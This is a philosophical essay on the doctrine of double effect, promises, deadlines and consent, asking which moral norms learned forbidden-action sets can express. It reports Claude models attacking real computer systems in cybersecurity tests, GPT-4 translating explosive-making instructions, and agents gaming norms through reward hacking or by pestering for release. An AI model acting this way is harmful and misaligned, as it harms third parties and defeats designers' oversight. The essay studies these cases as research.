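Many people think that an air force may bomb an arms factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not kill the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. The *doctrine of double effect* explains the difference by the attackers' intentions. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary.

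Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 sets four conditions for an act with a good effect and a bad one:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to be proportionate to it.

In a standard example, a doctor gives a dying patient a dose of morphine that will relieve great pain but hasten death. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to assume that opioids for pain relief tend to do this.) Giving a painkiller is a permissible kind of act, the doctor intends only the relief, the relief comes from the drug and not from the death, and the pain is severe. A lethal dose for kidney stones would be disproportionate, so foreseeing a harm without intending it is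 not enough to make an act permissible. Michael Walzer added that agents must try to keep the harm small, even if they have to accept more risk themselves.

Most of these conditions require nothing new of a constraint learner. Checking whether the act is of a permissible kind requires only the action. Checking whether the harm is a means to the good, and whether the good is large enough, requires a causal model of the environment. Only the condition about intention requires the agent's plan.

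### Two bombers with the same flight record

In Michael Bratman's version of the usual example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, one pilot plans to bomb a school to terrorise the enemy population. Another plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing this will also destroy the school next door. A learner could tell these pilots apart if their bombs landed in different places.

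McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, gives a case without that clue. Both pilots bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital, and both buildings are destroyed. The *tactical bomber* wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The *terror bomber* wants the children to die because he expects their deaths to make the enemy surrender, and he aims at the facility only because that is the best way to cause a big enough explosion. The pilots make the same movements and cause the same damage, and the war is won in either case.

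If the doctrine of double effect is correct, the tactical bomber may drop the bombs and the terror bomber may not. The two flights are then a matched pair, and any forbidden set must either forbid both or allow both. Recording the history doesn't help if the pilots had the same briefing and flew the same route, and a causal model doesn't help because the explosion is the same. The pilots differ only in their plans, so the norm belongs in the last row of the scale.

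Adding a variable for "the pilot intends the deaths" would help only if someone could set its value without already applying the norm, but people's judgements about intention partly depend on their moral verdicts. Suppose a man saves a rare wildflower by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. Some people would say he intended the death, yet would call the same death a side effect if he had diverted the trolley to save five people. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

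### What the pilots would do if the children moved

Bratman's account offers a way to detect an intention without asking anyone to label it, because he thinks intentions shape what people go on to think and do. A pilot who intends to kill the children has to work out how, for example by finding out when the hospital is full. He will reject other plans that conflict with this one, such as a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. If the children move to another building, he will go after them. The tactical bomber has no reason to do any of this. If the children leave, he still bombs the facility and is glad that they have gone.

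The pilots therefore follow different policies even though they act alike beside the hospital. Call that state $A$, and let $B$ be a state in which the children have moved to a building with no military target nearby. The tactical bomber bombs the facility in both states, while the terror bomber bombs the facility in $A$ and the children's new building in $B$. The forbidden set

$$C = \{(B, \text{bomb the new building})\}$$

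rules out the terror bomber's policy and allows the tactical bomber's. It expresses an ordinary rule against bombing civilians where there is no military target, and belongs in the first row of the scale.

For some purposes that rule is a good substitute for a rule about intention. McMahan imagines a commander who can send either an incompetent pilot with acceptable intentions or a skilled pilot who wants to kill the children. He thinks the skilled pilot would act wrongly but the commander is still permitted to send him, because the success of the mission matters more than the pilot's reasons. Someone designing a program might likewise care mainly about what it does across many situations.

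But the substitute doesn't prohibit anything that happens in $A$. If the children never move, the terror bomber kills them for the reason the doctrine forbids, and he never violates $C$. Deleting the option in $B$ to impose $C$ doesn't change his reasons either. A program built to win by terror could then behave like the tactical bomber in both states and still choose its target in $A$ in order to kill the children.

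As with the borrowed library book, what someone does later doesn't prove what they intended. The terror bomber may not have enough fuel to reach the new building. The tactical bomber may plan to attack civilians if the facility turns out to be empty, but not be acting on that plan now. A learner whose recordings all come from $A$ also has no evidence about $B$.

Sometimes a new option reveals the intention while the act is still under way. In a trolley case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a bystander can divert a trolley from a track with five people onto a branch with one man on it. The branch loops back to the main track, so the trolley will reach the five from the other side unless it hits the man and stops. Thomson thinks the bystander may divert it, just as she could if the branch led away. In McMahan's version, the bystander finds after throwing the switch that she can free the man in time.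 If the branch led away, she would clearly have to free him. On the loop she needs his body to stop the trolley, and leaving him there looks much like pushing him onto the track. McMahan concludes that she must free him and that she probably shouldn't have diverted the trolley. A forbidden set could include leaving him there without recording what she intended, but it would apply only once she can free him.

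### From a logic of intention to a test of it

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, put intention into the formal language. Their logic has operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends. For example, $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\varphi)$ means that agent $a$ intends at time $t$ that $\varphi$ be true. An act is permissible if it is not forbidden on other grounds, its net utility exceeds a threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They also stated a condition that the agent would rather not have to act, but left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

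Their program tests whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every statement about the things involved in the earlier effect and checking whether the later effect still follows. If a stone breaks a window, for example, the break no longer follows once the statements about the stone are deleted. Given the same background facts about both bombers, the program would give the same answer about means for each. It could separate them by their intentions only if those intentions were among the facts it received.

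Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) instead define intention in terms of the agent's preferences. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes their definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable in question, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no possible outcome is better. The paper shows that this definition gives the wrong result for a program that recommends videos and earns utility when someone watches. Sometimes the viewer falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program the most utility, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the definition, the program intends the viewer to watch when he is asleep, but not when its own recommendations keep him watching.

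Ward and colleagues propose a different test. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends the growth. In general, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's utility. Let $Y$ be a set of outcomes, and write $U_{Y_\pi}$ for the utility when those outcomes are fixed as they would be under $\pi$. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if, for some alternative,

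$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big],$$

and no smaller set would do. The last requirement excludes side effects, which could otherwise ride along in a larger set. (The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.) Expectations are taken in the agent's own model of the world, so what it intends depends on what it believes.

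To apply the test to the bombers, suppose each pilot values victory at 10, the children's deaths at −4 and the trouble of flying at −1. The tactical bomber believes only the loss of the facility would win the war, while the terror bomber believes only the deaths would.

| Option | Value to the tactical bomber | Value to the terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 5 | 5 |
| Stay at base | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at base, with the facility certain to be destroyed | 10 | 0 |
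| Stay at base, with the children certain to die | −4 | 6 |

The tactical bomber would rather stay at base if the facility were certain to be destroyed anyway, but would still rather fly if the children were certain to die anyway. By this test, he intends to destroy the facility but not to kill the children. The reverse is true of the terror bomber. Both pilots regret the deaths equally, so the test doesn't measure malice. This fits the doctrine, under which even a reluctant terror bomber acts wrongly.

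The test doesn't distinguish between the pilots if both believe that either the loss of the facility or the deaths would be enough to win the war. Staying at base is then worth 10 to each pilot if the facility is certain to be destroyed, and 6 if the children are certain to die. Both values exceed 5, so each pilot counts as intending both results. Yet a pilot could choose the facility as his target and know that the deaths would also help, without making them part of his plan. Ward and colleagues' definition uses only beliefs, utilities and the available policies, so it can't separate two pilots who share all of these and differ only in their plans.

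Whether a harm counts as intended also depends on how the modeller describes it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says that he needs the children only to *seem* dead until the war is over. If the modeller treats their deaths as the cause of the enemy's despair, the deaths are the bomber's means and he intends them. If the modeller treats the sight of motionless bodies as the cause, and death as a separate result of the blast, the deaths are a side effect. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. Warren Quinn answered that the pilot need not intend the harm itself for the objection to apply, as long as he deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose and harms them. This condition covers Bennett's bomber, but it also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others, so anyone who admires the soldier needs a different justification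 for his act.

### Measuring intention in artificial agents

Nobody can directly observe the utilities of most AI systems, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test. An observer intervenes to guarantee an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the system intended that outcome, provided that no smaller intervention would have had the same effect. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition for an agent that chooses the best policy after every such intervention and departs from an alternative policy only when doing so gives strictly higher utility.

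Earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game, used a test similar to moving the children. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so running right would both get the coin and reach the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was.

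Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. The test worked less well in another trial, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to the text's subject, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, which was all it was meant to do. This is a general problem for tests that edit a prompt.

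Later work has looked for graded measures. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents in Markov decision processes and a measure of how much influence they had. It also generates counterfactual versions of a harmful episode to get more evidence. The bomber case needs such variations because both pilots do everything needed to kill the children on the original flight.

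Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI agents from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and averaging the results. They have not yet tried this on real systems. The score is meant to help decide how much oversight a system needs, and two equally capable planners would get the same score even if only one of them intended a particular death.

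### Whether intention affects permissibility

Thomson thinks that an act's permissibility does not depend on the agent's intention. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb the facility, and you reply that it depends on what he would intend. Thomson finds this absurd, because the pilot needs to know about the target and the children, and he won't learn about them by examining his intentions. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), T. M. Scanlon agrees and argues that people confuse what an agent may do with how well the agent decided. If I break a promise for money, my greed is a flaw in my reasoning, but the act is wrong because I promised.

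Scanlon's own rule for the raid is that it must have a military objective, the attackers must take enough care to protect civilians, and the expected deaths must be proportionate. Under this rule, a raid that destroys the plant and also demoralises the country is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. If he is right, McMahan's two pilots get the same verdict, so they are not a matched pair. A forbidden set could express this norm if the state records the target, the precautions and the expected effects.

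The same approach covers a case that seems to depend on intention. You hear on the radio that a car has broken down while carrying medicine to a patient who will die without it, and you could easily restart the car. You may leave it if another car is carrying medicine to five people and you can't reach both, but not because the patient's death would provide organs for five people. Scanlon explains the difference by the duty to help, which has an exception for people who need the same help but none for people who would benefit from the patient's death. He does not explain it by whether you intend the death, which you would seem to do only in the second situation. A modeller could write Scanlon's rule into a forbidden set by banning "drive past" whenever nobody else needs the driver's help more, regardless of who needs organs.

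McMahan replies that the terror bomber already has his reason for bombing and can ask whether he may act on it, which is different from asking whether to look inward. McMahan also argues that Thomson's allies put more at risk than they realise. They object, among other things, that the pilot's intention makes no difference to the victims, who die either way. Suppose an enemy is about to murder a man, and you may refuse to save him because the recoil of your gun would break several of your bones. You realise that the man's organs could save several other people, so you shoot him yourself to keep them intact, and put up with the broken bones. The man would have died at the same time anyway, yet most deontologists would say that you violated his right not to be killed. If Thomson's allies can appeal to the agent's role in this case, they can't easily reject intention merely because it is a fact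 about the agent.

Other defenders dispute the examples. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that confounding factors weaken the cases in which someone seems to act permissibly with a bad intention. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, thinks the charge of absurdity rests on a misunderstanding and tries to clear it up by distinguishing types of act from particular acts. McMahan nevertheless estimated in 2009 that the critics had probably reduced double effect to a minority position among moral philosophers. For the bombers, Scanlon's account seems at least as good as the doctrine, since it gives the pilot something he can check before he takes off. It is less convincing for acts that seem to include an intention.

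Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes someone who tells your friends an embarrassing truth about you just to humiliate you. The truth would have come out anyway, and you would have admitted it if asked. Lillehammer thinks that calling this deliberate humiliation is enough to explain why it is wrong. Scanlon could point to a more general wrong, such as taking advantage of a person's vulnerability, but Lillehammer doubts that the explanation needs to go deeper.

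### Lies, insincere promises and mistakes

Lying is a harder test for the view that intention never matters. Two people each tell a tourist that the last train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. One misread the timetable. The other knows the right time and wants the tourist to miss the train. They say the same words in the same situation, and the tourist is stranded either way, but only the second person lied. On the traditional definition, a lie requires an intention to deceive. Ward and colleagues note that some researchers leave this out when they define lying for language models, because it is unclear what intention means for such a system. But under a definition that includes neither intention nor belief, either both speakers lied or neither did.

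An insincere promise works in the same way. Two borrowers each say "I'll pay you back on Friday", and only one means it. The other has done wrong as soon as he speaks, whether or not he pays on Friday. (The duty to pay, which both of them now have, depends on history rather than intention.) Scanlon can accept that the borrower's intention matters because the lender is relying on it. In his later book *Moral Dimensions*, as Lillehammer explains, he allows that intention can affect permissibility derivatively, through a more basic duty not to mislead people or exploit their mistaken beliefs about one's intentions.

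Whether intention matters in itself or only through a duty not to mislead is important to philosophers, but it doesn't affect whether a forbidden set can express the norm against insincere promises. A record that omits the borrower's intention doesn't show whether he misled the lender, so the sincere and insincere promises are still a matched pair. Scanlon's argument may therefore move the bombers out of the last row of the scale, but insincere promises stay there.

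Many wrongs, including lying, also depend on what the agent believes. In one of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants to kill his sick wife and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says Alfred may give it to her. McMahan answers that "permissible" has several senses, because we can judge an act by the facts, by the agent's evidence or by the agent's beliefs.

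These senses need different records. Suppose a nurse injects a patient from a vial that somebody else has mislabelled, and the injection kills him. If the state records the vial's contents, she violates a ban on injecting poison even though she had no way of knowing. If the state records only the label, she doesn't violate the ban, but neither would a nurse who had swapped the labels herself. A history of what each nurse saw and did would distinguish these two cases, but it would not distinguish two nurses who saw the same warning notice if only one of them took it in.

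An AI system's own statements may not be enough to show what it believed. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. Their instructions and written reasoning suggested this. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. In the reruns, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm when the signs of a real target were clearer, but stopped attacking only when they were unambiguous.

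## Promises and duties with deadlines

A promise usually leaves a trace because somebody heard it, whereas a pilot's intention may leave none in any record. Suppose Ruth and Judith are each sitting at the same kind of desk with a novel to finish. Yesterday Ruth promised to help her neighbour Sam carry a wardrobe upstairs this afternoon, and Judith promised nothing. If both stay in and read, Ruth does wrong and Judith doesn't. They are a matched pair because a model that records only the desk, the hour and the reading has the same state and action for both.

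Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that classifies an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator took it there, and as merely permitted if two demonstrators acted differently. If Ruth goes to Sam's and Judith reads, this learner classifies both actions as permitted, so the promise has no effect on what it learns. Adding one bit to the state, "has promised to help Sam this afternoon", puts the two women in different states. When the bit is on, the forbidden set can then contain every action except going to Sam's. So far the norm is like paying before leaving the café, and it belongs in the history row of the scale.

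### What one bit leaves out

That bit covers one promise. Next week Ruth may promise to feed a cat or keep a secret, and a modeller who added a bit for wardrobes couldn't have known to add these. The general norm is "do what you promised". If $P(s)$ is the list of promises in force in state $s$, the norm is the set

$$C = \{(s,a) : a \text{ is incompatible with some promise in } P(s)\}.$$

The actions incompatible with a person's promises form a valid forbidden set, but nobody could list them in advance, because people can promise almost anything. A learner that has seen people keep promises to carry wardrobes and feed cats won't know what a promise to keep a secret forbids, unless it has also learned to work out from what someone said what they may no longer do.

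Even the exact words of a promise can be a poor guide to what it requires. In an example from Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises*, Alice and Brandon agree that it would be nice to have a drink, and she says she will be in front of the pub at eight. If she turns up at eight and leaves a minute later, she has done what she said but still wronged him. Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can spot her in a crowd, but an equally visible yellow coat will generally do if she tells him in time. Leo promises Karen a model ship for her collection. If she then sells the collection and wants the ship for kindling, he no longer has to give it to her.

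Riedener and Schwind explain these cases by the *point* of a promise, which is a reason to do the thing for the other person's sake. This reason exists independently of the promise, and the promiser communicates it, often without stating it. Promising strengthens the reason and rules out acting on some of the reasons against it. Alice must therefore either come to the pub in a way that serves the point or do something else that clearly serves it at least as well. She can't send Brandon a live album instead, though it might cheer him up just as much, because a night out and a night in with a record are too different for the album to be clearly as good.

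If they are right, a transcript of a promise may not be enough to determine what it requires. "I'll be in front of the pub at eight" requires Alice to stay for a drink if she says it to her friend Brandon, but not if she says it to a courier collecting a parcel. The record also has to include the purpose of the promise, which may depend on how long it has been since the two friends last went out together.

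Promises also differ in weight, which matters when they conflict. Riedener and Schwind note that a promise to look after someone's horse is weightier than a promise to look after their thyme, and that a violinist's promise not to play on Sundays loses weight as her neighbour goes deaf. If Ruth can keep only one of two promises, banning every breach leaves her with no permitted option, as it did Sita. If the state recorded the weights, the set could ban only the breach of the weightier promise. Ruth would then have a permitted option, but the set would no longer show that she owes anything to the person she lets down.

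### Release, and why promises bind

If Sam rings at noon and tells Ruth not to bother, he releases her from her promise and she may read her novel. The state therefore has to include whether the promise is still in force and, if it was cancelled, who cancelled it, since Sam's sister can't release Ruth on his behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes H. L. A. Hart, who thought that a promise gives the person who receives it temporary authority over the other's will in that matter. A phone call is easy to record, but "only if you've got time" might be a release or just politeness.

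Release also gives a learning agent a way around the norm. A program that loses points for breaking promises, but not for asking to be released from them, has a reason to pester Sam until he releases it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses the term *norm avoidance* for agents gaming their norms, and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A designer could also ban pestering, but would then have to define which requests count as pestering.

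Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, and some of their answers require different records. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) contrasts the view that promise-breakers violate the rules of a useful or fair social practice with the view that they wrong the person whose expectations they disappoint. He holds the second view. Suppose Ruth deliberately leads Sam to expect her help, knowing that he wants to be assured of it, and both of them understand what she is doing. Scanlon's principle then requires her to help unless Sam consents to her not helping or she has a special justification.

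David Owens thinks promising exists because it serves a different interest. If you promise me a lift home, I can plan my evening, but I also gain the right to require you to drive me. Owens thinks people often want this authority for its own sake.

The two accounts differ when the person who accepts a promise does not believe it. Suppose two people each borrow money from a friend and promise repayment in the same words. One lender believes the promise, while the other has heard it too many times to believe it but accepts it anyway. The second lender does not expect repayment, so a defender of a theory like Scanlon's must either deny that the borrower has a duty to repay or find another source for that duty. On Owens's account, both lenders have the same authority. A record for Scanlon's theory must therefore include what the lender believed and wanted, whereas a record for Owens's needs only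 what the two people said and whether the lender accepted. The facts in the second record would be much easier to observe. The choice of account makes no difference for most promises, because the person who accepts the promise also believes it.

### A debt due by Friday

Ruth owes Sam £100 and may pay on any day from Monday to Friday. She may wait on each of the first four days, but she breaches her duty if she hasn't paid by the end of Friday. If the state records the day and whether she has paid, the forbidden set needs only one entry, which rules out every action except paying when it is Friday and she still owes the money.

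Now suppose she can make one bank transfer a day, and each fails independently with probability $q = 0.2$. If she waits on day $d$, she has $5-d$ attempts left, and the probability that all of them fail is $q^{5-d}$.

| Ruth waits on | Attempts left | Chance of missing the deadline even if she tries every day from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 0.16% |
| Tuesday | 3 | 0.8% |
| Wednesday | 2 | 4% |
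| Thursday | 1 | 20% |
| Friday | 0 | 100% |

When waiting becomes wrong depends on how much risk $\epsilon$ she may take with Sam's money:

$$C_\epsilon = \{(d, \text{unpaid}, \text{wait}) : q^{5-d} > \epsilon\}.$$

If the allowed risk of missing the deadline is 5 percent, she must start trying on Thursday. If it is 1 percent, she must start on Wednesday, and if it is 0.1 percent, on Monday. If no risk is allowed, she can't comply, because there is still a chance of about three in ten thousand that all five attempts fail. A hard constraint against missing the deadline would therefore rule out borrowing money from anyone.

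This norm belongs in the causal-model row because the failure rate is a fact about banks. She also needs to know how failures are related. If one fault would block every transfer that week, waiting until Friday doesn't add risk. But $\epsilon$ is a standard of diligence, which can't be derived from facts about banks. It should presumably be stricter if Sam needs the money for his rent.

A learner may also conclude that people must act promptly when they merely choose to. If every demonstrator pays on Monday, Scheutz and Little's first procedure makes paying on Monday obligatory, though they acknowledge that an action everybody takes may simply be the best one. Their second procedure, for duties without a fixed time, looks for states that all the recordings pass through and for facts that change between them. From shoppers who take different routes through a simulated supermarket, it can infer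 that a shopper must have a basket at some point and must have paid at some later point. Scheutz and Little report that their agent learned faster than the usual methods and broke no norms. However, this procedure doesn't infer deadlines, so it would learn that Ruth has to pay Sam but not by when.

### Helping some of the people who need it

Some duties have neither a deadline nor a fixed recipient. Philosophers since Kant have called a duty to help people in need *imperfect* if it leaves open whom to help, when and how much. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a different kind of duty. A delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge, and it has little latitude in rescuing people from the water because they will soon drown. Dargasz treats saving them as a task that the robot has to be trained to carry out, and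 not pushing people off the bridge as a constraint, which a designer can enforce by blocking actions.

Suppose ten people ask Ruth for help in a year and she must help at least three. No single refusal is wrong in itself. If the state includes how many people she has helped and how many requests are still to come, the forbidden set can contain every refusal that would leave her unable to reach three. For example, if she turns away the first seven people, she must help the last three.

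This gives the eighth person a claim on Ruth that the first seven lacked, only because of the order in which they asked. It also requires a number that few people would defend and a forecast of how many people will ask. A budget constraint avoids the forecast by requiring her to help three people a year on average. But she could meet it by helping each person with probability 0.3, and she would then help nobody in about 3 percent of years. Either version can be written down, but each replaces "some" with a number that the norm doesn't contain.

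### After a promise is broken

If Ruth forgets the wardrobe, she owes Sam an apology. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, meaning a duty that applies because someone has done something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday examples, such as having to pay a fine for returning library books late.

Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to formalise. His example has four sentences:

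1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

Here $O$ means "it ought to be that", $g$ means that Jones goes and $t$ means that he tells them. The natural translation of Chisholm's four sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, is $O(g)$, $O(g \to t)$, $\neg g \to O(\neg t)$ and $\neg g$. The first two imply $O(t)$ and the last two imply $O(\neg t)$. So Jones ought to tell them and ought not to, which standard deontic logic rules out, although the four sentences seem consistent.

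A forbidden set avoids the contradiction if the state records the time and what Jones has done. In the morning, the set bans staying at home. Once it is too late to go, the set bans telling the neighbours that he is coming. The bans don't clash because they apply in different states. A duty to apologise can be handled in the same way if the state also records what Ruth owes. Riedener and Schwind point out that what someone owes after breaking a promise can vary. A father who promised his children not to smoke, and then smoked at a party, must apologise and keep off cigarettes afterwards. Someone who promised her partner to be faithful, and ruined the relationship with an affair, doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate. In their view, what remains of the duty depends on whether the promise still has a point after the breach.

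A set of forbidden states or actions cannot rank better and worse ways of doing wrong that are available at the same moment. A classic example is the "gentle murder", in which you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to do it gently. The set includes both gentle and violent killing, with nothing to mark the gentle one as better. Similarly, if Ruth is going to let Sam down, she should at least ring him first, but a set that forbids letting him down forbids it whether or not she rings.

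Another problem with learning such duties appears in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni. Their algorithm turns a system of norms into a list of bad states, mandatory acts and prohibited acts, which is close to a forbidden set. They proved that adding a contrary-to-duty obligation to a system that requires full compliance makes no difference, because anyone who complies with the original duty never reaches the situation where the second one applies.

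Scobee and Sastry's learner can therefore learn the duty to keep promises or the duty to apologise for breaking them, but not both from the same recordings. Once its set of bans includes breaking promises, adding a ban on failing to apologise leaves the likelihood of the recordings unchanged. If the recordings include someone who broke a promise and apologised, the learner can learn the duty to apologise, but it can no longer ban the breach.

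Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni show the practical effect in a game about a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. He must keep out of areas where bandits attack, but if attacked he must hand over his goods instead of fighting. The only way to market runs through one such area, so if he complies fully he can never leave home. If the designer drops the first duty so that he can leave, his most profitable route goes through a second dangerous area that he could have avoided.

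### Temporal logic and restraining bolts

Later versions of the merchant do better because they put a price on each violation. They describe violations in *linear temporal logic*, in which $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Let $\beta$ be the event that creates a debt, $\alpha$ its payment and $\delta$ the deadline. Then

$$\Diamond\big(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha\ \mathcal{U}\ \delta)\big)$$

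is true of a history in which, at some point, the debt arises and remains unpaid until the deadline. A related formula covers duties to keep something up, such as keeping a secret until the wedding.

A program can translate such a formula into an automaton that tracks progress. For Ruth's debt, the automaton needs three conditions: nothing owed, payment due and deadline missed. Adding its current condition to the state records the relevant history there, much as the reward machine did for the office tasks. A forbidden set defined over this expanded state could ban the step into "deadline missed".

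In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues used these automata to build a *restraining bolt*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It gives a learning agent extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a formula. In 2024 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that this causes unwanted behaviour with conditional norms. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, don't cut it" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect the reward by lingering elsewhere. In one of their examples, the merchant earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for selling it. No single reward for leaving trees alone works, because it would have to exceed 103 points to stop him cutting wood but stay below 60 to stop him loitering among the bandits.

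Their *normative restraining bolt* instead punishes each violation and then resets the automaton so that it can detect the next one. When the punishment was 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over his goods when attacked, the merchant gave up his goods in the dangerous area he had to cross and then avoided the other. Because each violation is punished separately, he still has a reason to avoid further violations after the first.

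Neufeld and colleagues had chosen those punishments by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* how to calculate them from a ranking of the norms. They required the merchant to reach the market before sundown and ranked this deadline above staying out of danger. Under the ban on danger alone, he circled near home until the game ended. With punishments of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, he crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived on time. The deadline has the smaller punishment despite its higher rank, presumably because the merchant also earns points at the market and so already has a reason to go there.

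This version can also suspend a norm without retraining the agent, because it learns a separate value function for each norm. In one test, a permission to cut some wood came into force after 15 steps, and the merchant ignored the first tree and cut the second. A designer could treat Sam's release of Ruth the same way, by switching off her promise when he rings. But the calculation needs a lot of time and memory. For the two conflicting norms, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory on a small map.

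The 2026 version, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler), replaces the table of values with a neural network and tries 100 combinations of punishments to find good ones. It also drops the strict ranking of norms. If avoiding collisions always came first, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, since any trip carries some risk. The search can instead settle on punishments that allow slightly more violations of an important norm if this leads to far fewer violations of a lesser one.

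They tested it on Pac-Man, whose player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Another requires eating one before the score reaches 100. This norm conflicts with the first and takes priority over it. A third is a contrary-to-duty obligation to pause for a turn after eating a ghost. The table gives average results for proximal policy optimisation, the better of their two training methods on the conflicting norms.

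| Norms in force | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which the agent missed the deadline | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | n/a | 89% |
| Eat a ghost by 100 points | n/a | 5.6% | 83% |
| Both | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% |
| Both, and pause after eating a ghost | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90% |

With both norms in force, the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost. On average the agent came close to this, and it failed to pause about three times in a thousand games. When the norms conflicted, the other method, a deep Q-network, missed the deadline in 41 percent of games and won only 18 percent. Neufeld and colleagues also trained agents on images of the game instead of a list of its features. These agents could learn the ban and the deadline separately, but training failed when the two conflicted, which the researchers attribute to the long gap between passing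 up a ghost and being punished for it.

These improve on forbidden sets in handling deadlines, conflicts and duties after a breach. But the designer writes every formula, and the 2026 version assumes that the agent receives the facts that hold in each state from some other source. It has no rules about what counts as what, such as a rule that a nod counts as accepting a promise, although the merchant's first set of norms included such rules. Its formulas also use a fixed list of facts. They can express "pay Sam by Friday" or "help Sam with the wardrobe", but "do what you promised" would need a new formula, and perhaps new facts, each time Ruth made a promise.

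Because breaking a promise is penalized but not forbidden, a merchant who keeps his word at one market might break it at another that pays ten times as much.

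## Rights, consent and risk

When Sam told Ruth not to bother with the wardrobe, he released her from her promise, which nobody else could have done for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the terms philosophers use to describe this, which go back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Sam has a *claim* that Ruth help him if and only if Ruth has a duty *to Sam* to help him. A person has a *power* if they can change what they or others have a duty to do. Ruth used a power when she promised, because the promise gave Sam a claim, and Sam used one when he *waived* that claim.

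Many of people's most important claims against others do not depend on a promise. For example, a patient has a claim against everyone in the hospital that they not cut her open, and she can waive it for one surgeon and one operation.

### Surgery with and without consent

Two anaesthetised patients have identical appendicitis, and a surgeon is about to make the same incision in each. One agreed to the operation. The other refused it and agreed only to an examination. If the model records the patient's body and the surgeon's movements but not whether the patient consented, the two cases are a matched pair, even if both patients would recover equally well.

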